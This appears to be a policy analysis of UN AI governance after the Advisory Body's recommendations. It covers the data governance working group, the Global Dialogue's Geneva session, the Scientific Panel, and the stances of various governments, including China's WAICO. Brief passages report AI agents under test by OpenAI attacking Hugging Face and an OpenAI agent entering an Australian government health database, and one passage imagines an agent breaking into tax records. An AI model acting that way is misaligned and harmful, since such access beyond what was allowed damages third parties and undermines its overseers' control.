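The experts feared that countries would compete for AI business by weakening their data rules, and argued that only collective action could prevent this. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data likewise warns that developers may move training to places with the weakest protection. But a voluntary framework lets any country keep weak rules. It would work better if large buyers, such as public health services, refused models without proper provenance records, because developers would then have to meet the standard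 to sell to them, wherever they trained their models.

#### Capture by commercial interests

The experts wanted the framework to prevent capture by commercial interests, in which companies gain enough influence over the rules to weaken people's rights, but they did not explain how it would do so. Large companies can afford to send lawyers to every drafting meeting, while a small country's health ministry may send nobody. The resulting template could look neutral and still let a buyer pay once for data and indefinitely keep a model trained on it.

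Participants at ODET's consultations in Bangalore and Pretoria proposed a "data fiduciary", a neutral intermediary that would limit what users of the data could take and make sure they gave something back. They thought that AI4Bharat, an Indian research project, had gained a lot from public language data without giving an equivalent return, and that this showed the need for a fiduciary. ODET did not estimate the benefits on either side. A speech model that is free to use, for example, might be worth more to speakers of a language than a small payment.

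A fiduciary would also need protection from capture. If its income came from companies' access fees, it would have a reason to approve their requests. The framework could require it to publish its decisions and give people who provide data some say in appointing its managers.

### The working group on data governance

In 2025 the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD) set up the working group that governments had requested in the Global Digital Compact. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, lists four subjects that the group's recommendations may cover: basic principles, links between data systems, sharing the benefits of data, and safe data flows, including across borders. All four overlap with the experts' framework, but the group has no specific instruction to write model agreements.

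The group has 54 members, 27 of them from governments. UNCTAD's *Note on Membership* lists China, India, the United States, Brazil, Germany and Rwanda among the governments. Of the other 27 members, eight come from business, eight from civil society, seven from universities and four from technical organisations. Microsoft and Alibaba each have an employee in the group. The business members may have more staff and money for the work than the others. UNCITRAL and WIPO are among 29 international organisations that can take part as observers.

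#### Disagreements

Members disagreed about the group's purpose at its first meeting, in May 2025. According to CSTD's *Chair's Summary* (2025), the United States wanted countries to govern data nationally and use the group to exchange information and build skills. It opposed universal principles and reaffirming the SDGs in the group's work. Canada, Switzerland, Indonesia, Brazil and others wanted to keep the Compact's language on the SDGs, equity and inclusion. The Gambia and Anita Gurumurthy, director of IT for Change, also wanted explicit references to data sovereignty and to remedies for unequal power.

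Both sides could accept some technical work, since the United States favoured interoperability and a better understanding of different national rules. Alejandro Saucedo of the online retailer Zalando proposed shared terms, provenance tracking and thorough documentation as foundations for the group's report. These are close to the experts' plans for definitions and records of origin. Common principles and benefit-sharing are harder to agree on because they involve what companies and governments owe the people whose data they use.

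Members also argued over what to do if they could not agree. Austria, Switzerland and many others wanted the report to record different views. The United States insisted that everyone approve all published outputs, including any summary of disagreements, which would have let one member block even a description of its objections. Digital Watch's *Decoding the UN CSTD Working Group on Data Governance online series* (2025) covers a later discussion that described a "modified consensus", in which differing views can appear in the text without acting as vetoes. This makes a report easier to finish, but a report that records opposing positions gives governments less to implement.

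#### Progress up to December 2026

Draft terms from CSTD (2025) allowed at most five meetings, with the last by April 2026. The group's chair, Peter Major, died in autumn 2025, shortly before the third meeting. According to DENIC, members had prepared long working papers on all four subjects by the fifth meeting, in March 2026.

Governments had asked for practical examples to supplement the discussion of principles. In February 2026, ODET organised a workshop where members met people who run data commons, including the Malawi project. The request suggests that members found it hard to write useful principles without knowing how such projects work.

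UNCTAD's *6th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance* (2026) lists the "zero draft", or first full version, of the progress report as the agenda for 18 and 19 June. WIPO was due to co-organise a seventh meeting at its Geneva building in September. UNCTAD's *8th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance* (2026) gives 4 and 5 November as the dates for further work on the report.

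The zero draft is therefore the latest known output. In it, the group recognised that AI systems depend on the quality and provenance of data, and called for coordination between data governance and AI governance. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, whose representative Claire Melamed is one of the group's vice-chairs, wanted the group to go further. In a brief for members, it asked them to consider common expectations for provenance records, support for data trusts, and separate rules for training data and for the questions people type into a chatbot. The difference matters because a company can delete a stored question much more easily than it can remove information from a trained model.

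The group may still be within its deadline, because the General Assembly's eighty-first session continues until September 2027. The commission has also made data governance the priority theme of its next annual session, in 2027, according to a World Health Organization submission (WHO, 2026). Members could use that session to ask UNCITRAL for a model agreement on training data, even if they still disagree about universal principles.

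## What became of the intergovernmental dialogue?

Governments created the dialogue that the experts proposed, and 163 countries sent delegations to its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. But the dialogue meets half as often as the experts wanted, and governments dropped the idea of using it to share news of serious AI incidents.

In recommendation 2, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI gave the meetings four purposes. Governments would share what had worked in regulating AI, try to make their rules more compatible, and discuss the Scientific Panel's reports. They would also voluntarily tell one another about serious incidents that their own agencies had struggled to handle.

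Compatible rules would save companies and regulators work. Suppose a company sells an AI tool for reading X-rays in ten countries, and each health ministry requires a different safety test. If the ministries agreed on what a test report should contain, the company could write one report instead of ten, and each ministry could still refuse to approve the tool.

The experts suggested two meetings a year alongside existing UN events, one mainly on opportunities and the other mainly on risks. Governments would present their national approaches in one part of each meeting, and companies and civil society groups would contribute in another. Smaller workshops could cover narrower subjects, such as how serious an incident must be before anyone has to report it. The experts did not want the dialogue to govern every aspect of AI, which they called "impossible and undesirable" because states' interests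 differ too much.

### The 118 countries outside

The UN experts' main argument for a new forum was that 118 countries had joined none of the seven AI governance initiatives the experts counted. Most of the other 75 had joined only one or two. The absences were heavily concentrated in certain regions.

| UN regional group | Countries in none of the seven initiatives |
|---|---|
| **Africa** | 48 of 54 |
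| **Asia and the Pacific** | 44 of 54 |
| **Latin America and the Caribbean** | 25 of 33 |
| **Eastern Europe** | 1 of 23 |
| **Western Europe and others** | 0 of 29 |

The experts left out regional agreements, such as those of the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, as well as UN ones. They also did not count a country as taking part merely because it belonged to the European Union or the African Union. The 118 could therefore include a government that had helped write its region's AI policy. They could also include a government with its own AI law, because the experts counted only international initiatives.

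The seven initiatives also required very different levels of effort. One was the group drafting a Council of Europe treaty, while others were declarations that ministers could endorse at a summit. A country's score could therefore depend on a single meeting. Brazil, China and Ireland endorsed the 2023 Bletchley summit declaration but not the ministerial statement from Seoul six months later, while Mexico and New Zealand did the reverse.

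People have since used the figure to claim more than it shows. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, wrote that 118 countries "remain excluded" from international initiatives, although the experts' data end in mid-2024. In the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, an automatic transcript of a press briefing, the Estonian co-chair Rein Tammsaar recalled hearing that more than 100 countries had no involvement at all in AI affairs, which is much broader than what the experts measured.

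The experts' count still supports the case for a forum open to all countries, because most of the 118 countries could not join the G7 or the G20. Some of the other initiatives accept new members, but the experts doubted that enough countries would join quickly enough.

### From recommendation to resolution

Negotiations on the Dialogue and the Scientific Panel began in New York in January 2025, led by Costa Rica and Spain. Governments soon dropped the experts' timetable. By the end of February, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) proposed that the Dialogue meet "at least once annually" and produce only non-binding results. The first full draft, in March, specified one meeting a year. CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* shows that the negotiators then hoped to hold the first meeting in September 2025.

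The proposal for governments to meet twice a year returned in May, this time as a new "Plenary on AI" under the General Assembly, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*. An independent committee would have chosen the Panel's members, and governments and the Secretary-General would each have supplied half of that committee. The next draft, on 4 June, included neither the plenary nor the committee.

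#### Criticism of the June draft

Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation, had welcomed the May draft but called its successor a "clear regression". In *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), it objected that governments would control the choice of Panel members and that other groups would have only a small part in the Dialogue, and it called for formal links to the UN's human rights bodies. It also worried about limiting the work to non-military AI, because many systems have both civilian and military uses. A government could, for example, use the same facial recognition software at an airport and on a battlefield.

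The June draft was weak on conflicts of interest as well. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) only encouraged candidates for the Panel to disclose them. It also had the Secretary-General propose a "closed list" of 40 names, which the General Assembly would presumably have had to accept or reject as a whole.

Negotiators fixed some of these problems within three weeks. The United Nations draft of 24 June made disclosure compulsory, removed the word "closed" and limited each country to two Panel members. Later versions applied the same limit to employers and required the Secretary-General to publish the selection criteria. But negotiators did not restore the independent committee or add the human rights links, and they made the exclusion of military AI more explicit.

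It is hard to establish how much the critics influenced these changes. Developing countries had also refused to support the June draft, for different reasons. They wanted more help building AI capacity, and the next version described that help in much more detail.

#### A weaker outcome

Negotiators repeatedly changed their minds about what the Dialogue should lead to. In May they planned a declaration for the General Assembly to adopt. In early June they replaced it with a chapter in the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, and three weeks later they replaced the chapter with a separate Assembly resolution on AI governance. Under the United Nations draft of 17 July, governments would negotiate a declaration that companies and civil society groups could also endorse.

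The final text mentions neither a declaration nor negotiations. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will hold consultations "to agree on common understandings" about priorities. Governments could still write these understandings down, but they don't have to adopt them formally. This probably made it easier for the Assembly to approve the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025. *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part* (Mishra and Manger, 2025) called the agreement a "timely and substantive step" at a time when consensus was rare.

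The resolution provided for a launch event during the General Assembly's high-level week in September 2025, when many heads of government are in New York. On 31 October the Assembly's president appointed Tammsaar and Egriselda López, the UN ambassadors of Estonia and El Salvador, to lead the first Dialogue.

### How the Dialogue differs from the recommendation

| Question | What the Advisory Body recommended | What governments agreed |
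|---|---|---|
| **How often does it meet?** | Twice a year | Once a year, for up to two days |
| **Who may speak?** | Governments in one part of each meeting, companies and civil society in another | Governments and "all relevant stakeholders", with a separate high-level segment for governments |
| **What comes out of it?** | Shared practice and common understandings, in no fixed form | A summary by the co-chairs each year, and common understandings between governments in 2027 |
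| **What happens with serious incidents?** | Governments share them voluntarily | No provision for sharing them |

Meeting once a year saves money, which matters because governments gave the Dialogue no new funds from the UN's regular budget, but it also makes the Dialogue slow to respond. A government that doesn't raise a problem in July has to wait until the following May. By then, companies may have released several new generations of models.

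Governments largely followed the experts on who may speak, and went further by letting every UN member take part in the Dialogue. The experts had thought that a rotating group of countries might attend some discussions. Outside groups can join the plenary and the thematic discussions, but only governments will agree on the common understandings, although the co-chairs must take other contributions into account.

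#### Incident sharing

The resolution lists seven subjects for the Dialogue, including safe and trustworthy AI, human rights and open-source software, but not incidents. A minister could still describe an incident in a speech about safety, but governments are not required to report incidents, and officials have no agreed form or contact point for doing so.

A large public meeting would be a poor place for sensitive reports anyway. If an AI agent had broken into a country's tax records, the government would hardly want to explain the weakness to 162 other delegations and many companies. It would need a confidential channel that worked within hours or days. The experts had not designed one either. They had only suggested a workshop on when to report, so governments gave up a useful principle that had no working system behind it.

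Smaller groups may fill the gap. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* lists incident sharing among the topics rich countries discussed at a 2026 summit hosted by France, with India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt as partners. Such a group can keep information confidential more easily than the whole UN, but the countries outside it, which often have the fewest security experts, would be the last to be warned.

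### The Scientific Panel

The experts wanted the dialogue to start from independent evidence, and governments kept this part of the proposal. The Panel's 40 members assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. They publish one summary report a year, which may inform policy but not prescribe it, and can add shorter briefs when they think them necessary.

The Panel's members serve for three years in a personal capacity. Secretary-General Guterres ran an open call and recommended 40 people, whom the General Assembly then appointed. He could not choose UN employees and had to balance regions, genders and academic fields. The Panel first met on 3 March 2026. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, who presented its preliminary report at a UN press briefing a week before the Geneva session.

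#### Independence from governments

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke compares the Panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments help choose the questions the IPCC examines, review its drafts and approve its summaries for policymakers. A full cycle takes six or seven years. The AI Panel produced its preliminary report about four months after it first met, and governments had no right to approve it.

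This makes the Panel faster and gives governments less opportunity to remove findings they dislike. But governments can also dismiss the Panel's findings more easily, because they have not approved them line by line. The faster pace also gives reviewers less time to find mistakes. Oweke notes that the short briefs receive less scrutiny than the annual reports.

Negotiators disagreed over how independent the Panel should be from governments. Developing countries wanted governments to give the Panel some administrative guidance and have more say in nominations, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke represented the developing countries, so he knows the talks well but was not a neutral observer.

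#### Independence from companies

Governments agreed more readily that technology companies should not influence the Panel. Yet four of its 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology firms, according to Oweke. The four cannot outvote the other 36, and they may know things about advanced models that outsiders don't, but they would be in a difficult position if the Panel had to assess a failure at their own employer.

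Panel members must disclose conflicts of interest when nominated and keep their disclosures up to date. The resolution does not require the Panel to publish them, or a member with a conflict to withdraw from a discussion. Governments could not agree on detailed working rules and, as Oweke explains, left open how the Panel would get them. They also invited companies and other donors to contribute voluntarily to the Panel. Donors must make their contributions public, which is a useful safeguard, but a company could still help pay for work that assesses its products.

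#### From evidence to discussion

The Panel presents its annual report at each Dialogue. Up to twice a year, its co-chairs also update governments in the General Assembly and hear their views. In Geneva, the Panel presented its preliminary report right after the opening ceremony, so speakers could refer to the same evidence on matters such as how few countries have most of the world's compute.

Information flows less easily from the Dialogue to the Panel. In early 2025, negotiators planned to let Dialogue participants suggest subjects for the Panel to study, but the final resolution does not include this arrangement. For example, a group of African universities could use a session to propose a study of AI in local languages, but the Panel would not have to reply.

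The short briefs are partly a response to what the Panel calls an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers want reliable data before they legislate, but the technology has often changed by the time the data exist (The Next Web, 2026). In September 2026 the Panel issued a brief on a July incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had published two technical reports on the incident in late August (Kahn, 2026).

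The brief is the closest the new UN bodies have come to the incident sharing that the experts proposed. It appeared about two months after the attack, when the next Dialogue was still eight months away. But the Panel cannot demand a company's records, so it has to rely on what companies, victims and outside investigators are willing to reveal. It would have had much less to work with if OpenAI had kept quiet. A brief published weeks later also comes too late to help a government stop an attack in progress.

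### Two days in Geneva

The co-chairs spent eight months consulting governments and other groups. Tammsaar said they received more than 1,500 written submissions. When they asked for volunteers to help lead the thematic discussions, almost 200 people and organisations sent 366 expressions of interest, according to their letter (United Nations (2026)).

The session drew more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers, according to CADE's account of the co-chairs' summary. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives a figure of over 4,200, from more than 170 countries. The larger figure probably counts everyone who registered, since Tammsaar gave almost the same number for registrations in his closing speech.

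Even by the lower figures, the Dialogue reached countries that other initiatives had missed. If 163 of the UN's 193 members attended, at most 30 were absent. Even if all of those were among the experts' 118 countries, at least 88 of the 118 were in Geneva. Attending a meeting takes less commitment than adopting a set of principles, but access was the problem the experts had most wanted to solve.

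Because the dialogue was open to everyone, each speaker had little time. The timetable in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* allowed two hours for government speeches on the first day, and the programme for the second day added an hour and a half. Split equally among all 163 delegations, that time would have given each about 77 seconds. Camelli and de Mooij had warned in January against two days of scripted national statements. The thematic discussions partly avoided this, but ministers read prepared speeches for much of the plenary. In her closing remarks, López hoped for more time to hear all the speakers.

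Outside groups spoke alongside governments, whereas at many UN meetings they speak only after governments have finished. The automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* shows the head of Current AI, a non-profit partnership that promotes open AI tools, speaking between a Chilean minister and a Russian deputy minister. She described a chatbot that her organisation was about to launch, with a model from Switzerland, computing power from Finland and data from India.

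#### The co-chairs' summary

López and Tammsaar published an 18-page summary on 8 September. They identified four areas of emerging agreement, which the UN Innovation Network reproduces:

- AI could do much for development, but countries need the capacity to use it well, not just access to it.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still determine who benefits, so investment and cooperation are essential.
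- Developers and governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring existing efforts together.

Few governments would object to any of these four points, which contain no deadline, sum of money or task for a particular country. The points are also the co-chairs' own reading of the discussion, so governments have not committed to them.

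#### Pledges and practical tools

Guterres proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge at the opening session, according to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. Companies would test systems for child safety, under independent oversight, before children could use them. They would also prevent their AI from producing sexual images of children and connect a child in distress to a real person. These commitments are much more specific than the summary's wording on children. But when a journalist asked that day whether the pledge was ready for endorsement, neither the co-chairs nor the Assembly's president gave a date.

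The co-chairs also set up a Partnerships Hub, where governments and organisations list projects that others can join. This could help a small ministry find a partner, although listing projects doesn't create new ones. UN agencies used the session to launch an expanded version of another directory, the AI Resource Hub. Their analysis covered 623 UN initiatives on AI, of which only 87 involved more than one UN body. This supports the experts' complaint about poor coordination, which the UN can act on without waiting for governments to agree.

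The AI for Good Global Commission, launched the same week, is separate from the Dialogue. It belongs to a summit that the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, held in Geneva immediately after the Dialogue. The commission's more than 40 members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that civil society groups and academics protested at having no seats on it. They had been able to speak in the Dialogue.

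### Is it only talk?

At the press briefing on the first day, a reporter asked whether anything concrete would come out of the meeting. López pointed to the coming summary, the Partnerships Hub and the common understandings planned for 2027, none of which obliges a government or company to do anything.

Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, told the summit that agreement among 193 states was almost impossible, according to Stokel-Walker. Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, thought binding global rules were essentially out of reach in the current political climate. If they are right, the Dialogue could meet for years without producing any rules.

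Technical standards bodies may write the rules in the meantime. Stokel-Walker reports that they are already deciding how to test AI models. The ITU adopted a standard for comparing large general-purpose models in March 2025, and a Chinese state-backed institute is leading work to put such testing into practice. A standard is voluntary at first, but governments can write it into law and large customers can demand it. A country that joins the Dialogue but sends no engineers to the standards meetings may have little influence on these rules.

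#### The case for a universal forum

Supporters of the Dialogue reply that rules need a shared foundation. Tech Policy Press' *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* compares AI with aviation, where governments created a UN agency in 1944 to replace conflicting national rules, and accident rates later fell sharply. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that only the UN brings every country together on formally equal terms, but accepts that including everyone makes it harder to agree on more than the minimum all countries will accept.

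The history of aviation only partly supports the argument. Governments founded the agency through a treaty, and the Dialogue cannot negotiate treaties. Common rules for aircraft also came before universal membership. Fifty-two states signed the treaty in 1944, and the Soviet Union did not join until 1970.

Baerbock made a similar point in Geneva, saying that countries did not have to wait for all 193 states to agree and that progress at the UN had always needed smaller alliances. Her example was India's response to Grok, a chatbot that people had used to create fake nude images of women and girls. She said the company quickly disabled the feature once India threatened to keep Grok out of its market. A country with a much smaller market could not count on the company to respond the same way.

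Some rules can thus work without a universal forum, which matters most when a rule fails unless nearly everyone follows it. The experts feared that developers would move to the countries with the weakest safety rules, and thought that bans on particular uses of AI would work only with worldwide support. For the most advanced models, an agreement between the few countries that host them would achieve more at first than a text signed by 150 others. But the experts observed that a given AI system gets cheaper over time. If only two countries can build a dangerous system today, 20 may be able to build it in a few years, and an agreement between the first two would then no longer be enough.

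The Dialogue can prepare for that by helping officials from many countries get to know each other and use the same terms. This has some value, especially in a crisis, but it is hard to measure and easy to exaggerate. The charge that the Dialogue is only talk is accurate for the first session, and whether it produces more than talk depends mainly on the second.

### New York, May 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside the UN's annual forum on science and technology for development. New co-chairs, again one from a developed and one from a developing country, will lead it. The Panel will present its first full annual report, and governments will try to agree on the common understandings.

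At the close of the dialogue in Geneva, Tammsaar said that the world lacked "practical mechanisms" rather than ambition or principles. He passed on a challenge to arrive in New York with specific commitments and named supporters for them. For example, a government could promise to train 50 safety testers from other countries by the end of 2028.

Camelli and de Mooij proposed a more ambitious plan before the first session. Governments would use two Dialogues to prepare a "roadmap" with six annexes, including a common framework for testing the most advanced models and minimum requirements for documenting AI systems. The documentation requirements resemble the shared test report for X-ray tools and would be useful even if governments agreed on nothing else. But the Dialogue has no mandate to negotiate the annexes, so governments would have to do that elsewhere. As of December 2026, only five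 months remain before the second Dialogue, and a short list of priorities is a more realistic aim than six finished texts.

The fund may also come up again. Baerbock told reporters in July that it would be set up in the months before the New York session, but she could not give an amount.

The common understandings will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact, which begins after September 2027. Governments can use that review to decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue, and on what terms. They could restore the second annual meeting or add a channel for reporting incidents. They could also let the Dialogue end after two sessions, because the resolution specifies a place and occasion only for the 2026 and 2027 meetings.

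## Which governments support the proposals, and which resist them?

Most governments have supported the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel, while the United States has opposed both. Support for the fund is harder to measure because there is no record of a vote on creating it or of any government pledging money. The data framework has no text yet, so governments' views on it can only be inferred from their arguments about other data rules.

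### The vote on the Scientific Panel

The clearest evidence of where governments stand is the recorded vote of 12 February 2026, in which the General Assembly appointed the 40 experts whom Secretary-General Guterres had recommended for the Panel. The United States had requested the recorded vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

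Ukraine objected to the expert nominated by Russia, not to the Panel itself. Its representative said the expert had close links to Russian institutions and helped manage a large state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so Ukraine could not reject that expert alone.

The other 72 UN members did not vote. Some may have been absent, and a country that owes two years of contributions can lose its vote. The 117 votes in favour came from about three-fifths of the membership, which is a clear majority but does not show that nearly every government wanted the Panel.

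Governments were far more divided in November 2026, when an Assembly committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The two votes were on different texts, so the drop from 117 to 79 does not mean 38 governments changed their minds. Some governments may support appointing scientists to review evidence but not the larger step of agreeing on how to govern AI.

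### The United States

American policy changed with the administration. In March 2024, under President Biden, the United States led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than 120 countries co-sponsored the text and that the Assembly adopted it unanimously. The resolution encouraged governments to help developing countries get access to AI, which is also the purpose of the fund.

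In August 2025, the Trump administration let the AI resolution that created the Panel and the Dialogue pass without a vote. It was willing to vote alone against a text that day, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* shows, since it cast the only vote against one on cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics.

The United States made its opposition explicit a month later. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* dates the change to a Security Council debate the day before the Dialogue's launch event. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

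#### The American case

Before the February vote, the American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and said her country objected out of concern for sovereignty. She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that she said will decide economic and strategic competition between countries.

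Neither body can issue binding rules, so the American worry makes more sense as a prediction about where the two might lead. At the same meeting, the Group of 77's representative called for "comprehensive international frameworks" on AI. Slodkowski (2026) reported in *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* that Guterres asked world leaders in September to work towards a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. A government that doesn't want such a framework has some reason to oppose the meetings where others might design one.

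Competition explains the American position better than the argument about the UN's mandate does. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's known AI compute, so common rules would cover more activity there than in any other country. The mandate argument is weaker because the United States itself brought AI to the General Assembly in 2024, and the UN has discussed technology and development for decades.

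#### Signs of change in 2026

By June, American officials were distinguishing global rules from cooperation on particular dangers. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, remained opposed to frameworks negotiated in international bodies but said the government was still talking to allies about joint responses to some national security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

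The United States also took part in the Geneva session in July. It sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, while many other countries sent ministers. Brookings reports that she spoke about economic growth, wider use of AI and protecting liberty.

The General Assembly's high-level week in September put more pressure on Washington to discuss safety. On 23 September France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including the risk that people could lose control of it. France argued that AI is a matter of international security because it gives more people access to dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

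Kratsios told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. This was a little softer than his speech a year earlier, because he objected to what dialogue might become rather than to dialogue itself. But he said it in the UN body responsible for peace and security, the subject his government wants the UN to concentrate on. Moving AI to the Security Council would therefore not be enough to win American support for common rules.

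The United States and China reached a narrow but more practical agreement on AI incidents, which the Center on International Cooperation lists among the week's main developments. The two countries with the most compute have taken on, between themselves, part of the incident sharing that governments left out of the Dialogue. Other countries will benefit only if these two pass on their warnings.

There is no comparable sign of progress on the fund or the data framework. The United States is cutting its spending on the UN, and in the UN working group on data governance it has argued that each country should govern data for itself.

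### China and the World AI Cooperation Organization

China supports a UN role in AI and wants it to focus on helping poorer countries. In July 2024, it sponsored a General Assembly resolution on building AI capacity, which had more than 140 co-sponsors and passed unanimously, according to Mills. After the February vote, China's representative urged the Scientific Panel to make capacity-building a "core issue".

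These positions fit the fund's purpose but cost China nothing. China has also created an organization of its own, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and governments signed its founding agreement a year later, ten days after the Geneva session of the Dialogue opened.

#### Who has joined?

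On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a global AI co-operation body. Ten were African, 12 were Asian, and the others included Brazil, Cuba, Serbia and Russia, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed at the end of the month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

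China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members of WAICO by 9 November. China's legislature had ratified the agreement three days earlier, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). China was the first country to ratify it. *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency, quotes a ministry spokesman as saying that the ministry would now press ahead with getting the organisation running. WAICO thus has a treaty and many signatories, but was still being set up within the past two months.

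Delegations from 163 countries attended the two-day meeting in Geneva, more than four times the membership of WAICO, China's organisation. These numbers don't support Mills's claim that WAICO is attracting lower-income countries faster than the UN can reach them. But signing a treaty is a bigger commitment than attending a meeting, and WAICO gathered its signatures in under four months.

#### What does it offer?

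The founding agreement commits WAICO to promoting both cooperation and "global governance" on AI, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The ministry has since described WAICO's focus as practical cooperation and capacity-building for the global South. Its announcements of the signing and the ratification don't specify a budget, an amount of compute or rules for choosing projects.

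China has made the most specific offer. At the Shanghai conference where WAICO began, President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If about 130 countries shared the places equally, each could train about 38 people. That could staff a small national AI office in a country with very few specialists, but it would not provide computers or data in local languages.

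Chinese planners also published a collection of successful AI projects from more than 20 countries and an action plan for cooperation in eight areas, including computing and security. The project examples can save a ministry time if they describe costs and failures as well as successes.

#### Does WAICO compete with the UN fund?

WAICO and the fund could help many of the same countries without interfering with each other. Tanzania, for example, could send 38 officials to China for training and ask the UN fund to pay for recordings in Swahili and other local languages. Guterres evidently saw no conflict. He attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an AI governance initiative that Xi had launched in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

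The fund and WAICO are more likely to compete for donors than for recipients. China is one of the few countries with enough money, chips and engineers to make a large contribution to the fund. If it gives its support through WAICO instead, it keeps more influence over how the support is used and gets more of the credit. Russia and Brazil might also prefer an organisation they helped to found. Other donors could then treat AI aid as a contest between China and the West and also spend through their own programmes.

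The fund would still have a purpose, because most poor countries are outside WAICO. Thirteen African countries had signed by the end of July, and at least 40 had not, even if the unnamed 38th member is African. Unlike China, the UN could also offer help that does not come from one of the two leading AI powers. A ministry that trains its staff on one country's or one company's systems may find it hard to switch later.

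Guterres's proposed coordination platform, where donors would compare spending plans without pooling money, would be the obvious place to reduce duplication. This would work only if China and WAICO took part, and China has not said in any of its announcements of WAICO that it will take part.

### Developing countries in the Group of 77

The Group of 77 supports the Dialogue and the Panel because it wants its members, more than 130 developing countries, to have a say in how the world governs AI. The bloc usually negotiates alongside China at the UN. Uruguay spoke for the bloc at the February meeting and regretted that anyone had called for a vote.

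These countries have also pushed hardest for practical help, as they did over the June 2025 draft of the resolution. In the consultations before Geneva, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. That ranking covers all governments that replied, but developing countries are a large majority of UN members.

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, gave a figure that helps to explain their priorities. According to Mills, he said that researchers and developers in all 54 African countries together had fewer than 1,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. The figure excludes company-owned chips that researchers cannot use, and Africans can rent others abroad. Even so, one modest regional centre could double the number.

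The bloc has much to gain from the fund, and the South Centre, which represents developing countries, called for it in Geneva. But these countries would mostly receive money, so their support leaves open who would pay. On data, Brazil, Indonesia and the Gambia have asked for principles that mention equity or unequal power. That goes further than the experts' framework, which would have created no new rights.

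Members of the bloc do not always act together on AI. Paraguay voted with the United States in February. Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan joined China's organisation, while Argentina, Chile and Panama joined an American partnership on technology supply chains.

### India

India has supported many of the fund's aims through voluntary projects. In February 2026 it hosted the first of the global AI summits to take place in a developing country. By March, 92 countries had signed the summit's declaration, according to the South Centre.

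The declaration lists several projects that resemble parts of the experts' plan. They include a charter on access to basic AI resources and a collection of successful AI uses that other countries can copy, much like the fund's proposed library. A set of shared tools and benchmarks would help developers test their systems, and a network of scientific institutions would pool research capacity. None requires governments to pay into a shared fund, and the declaration's emphasis on national sovereignty leaves each country in control.

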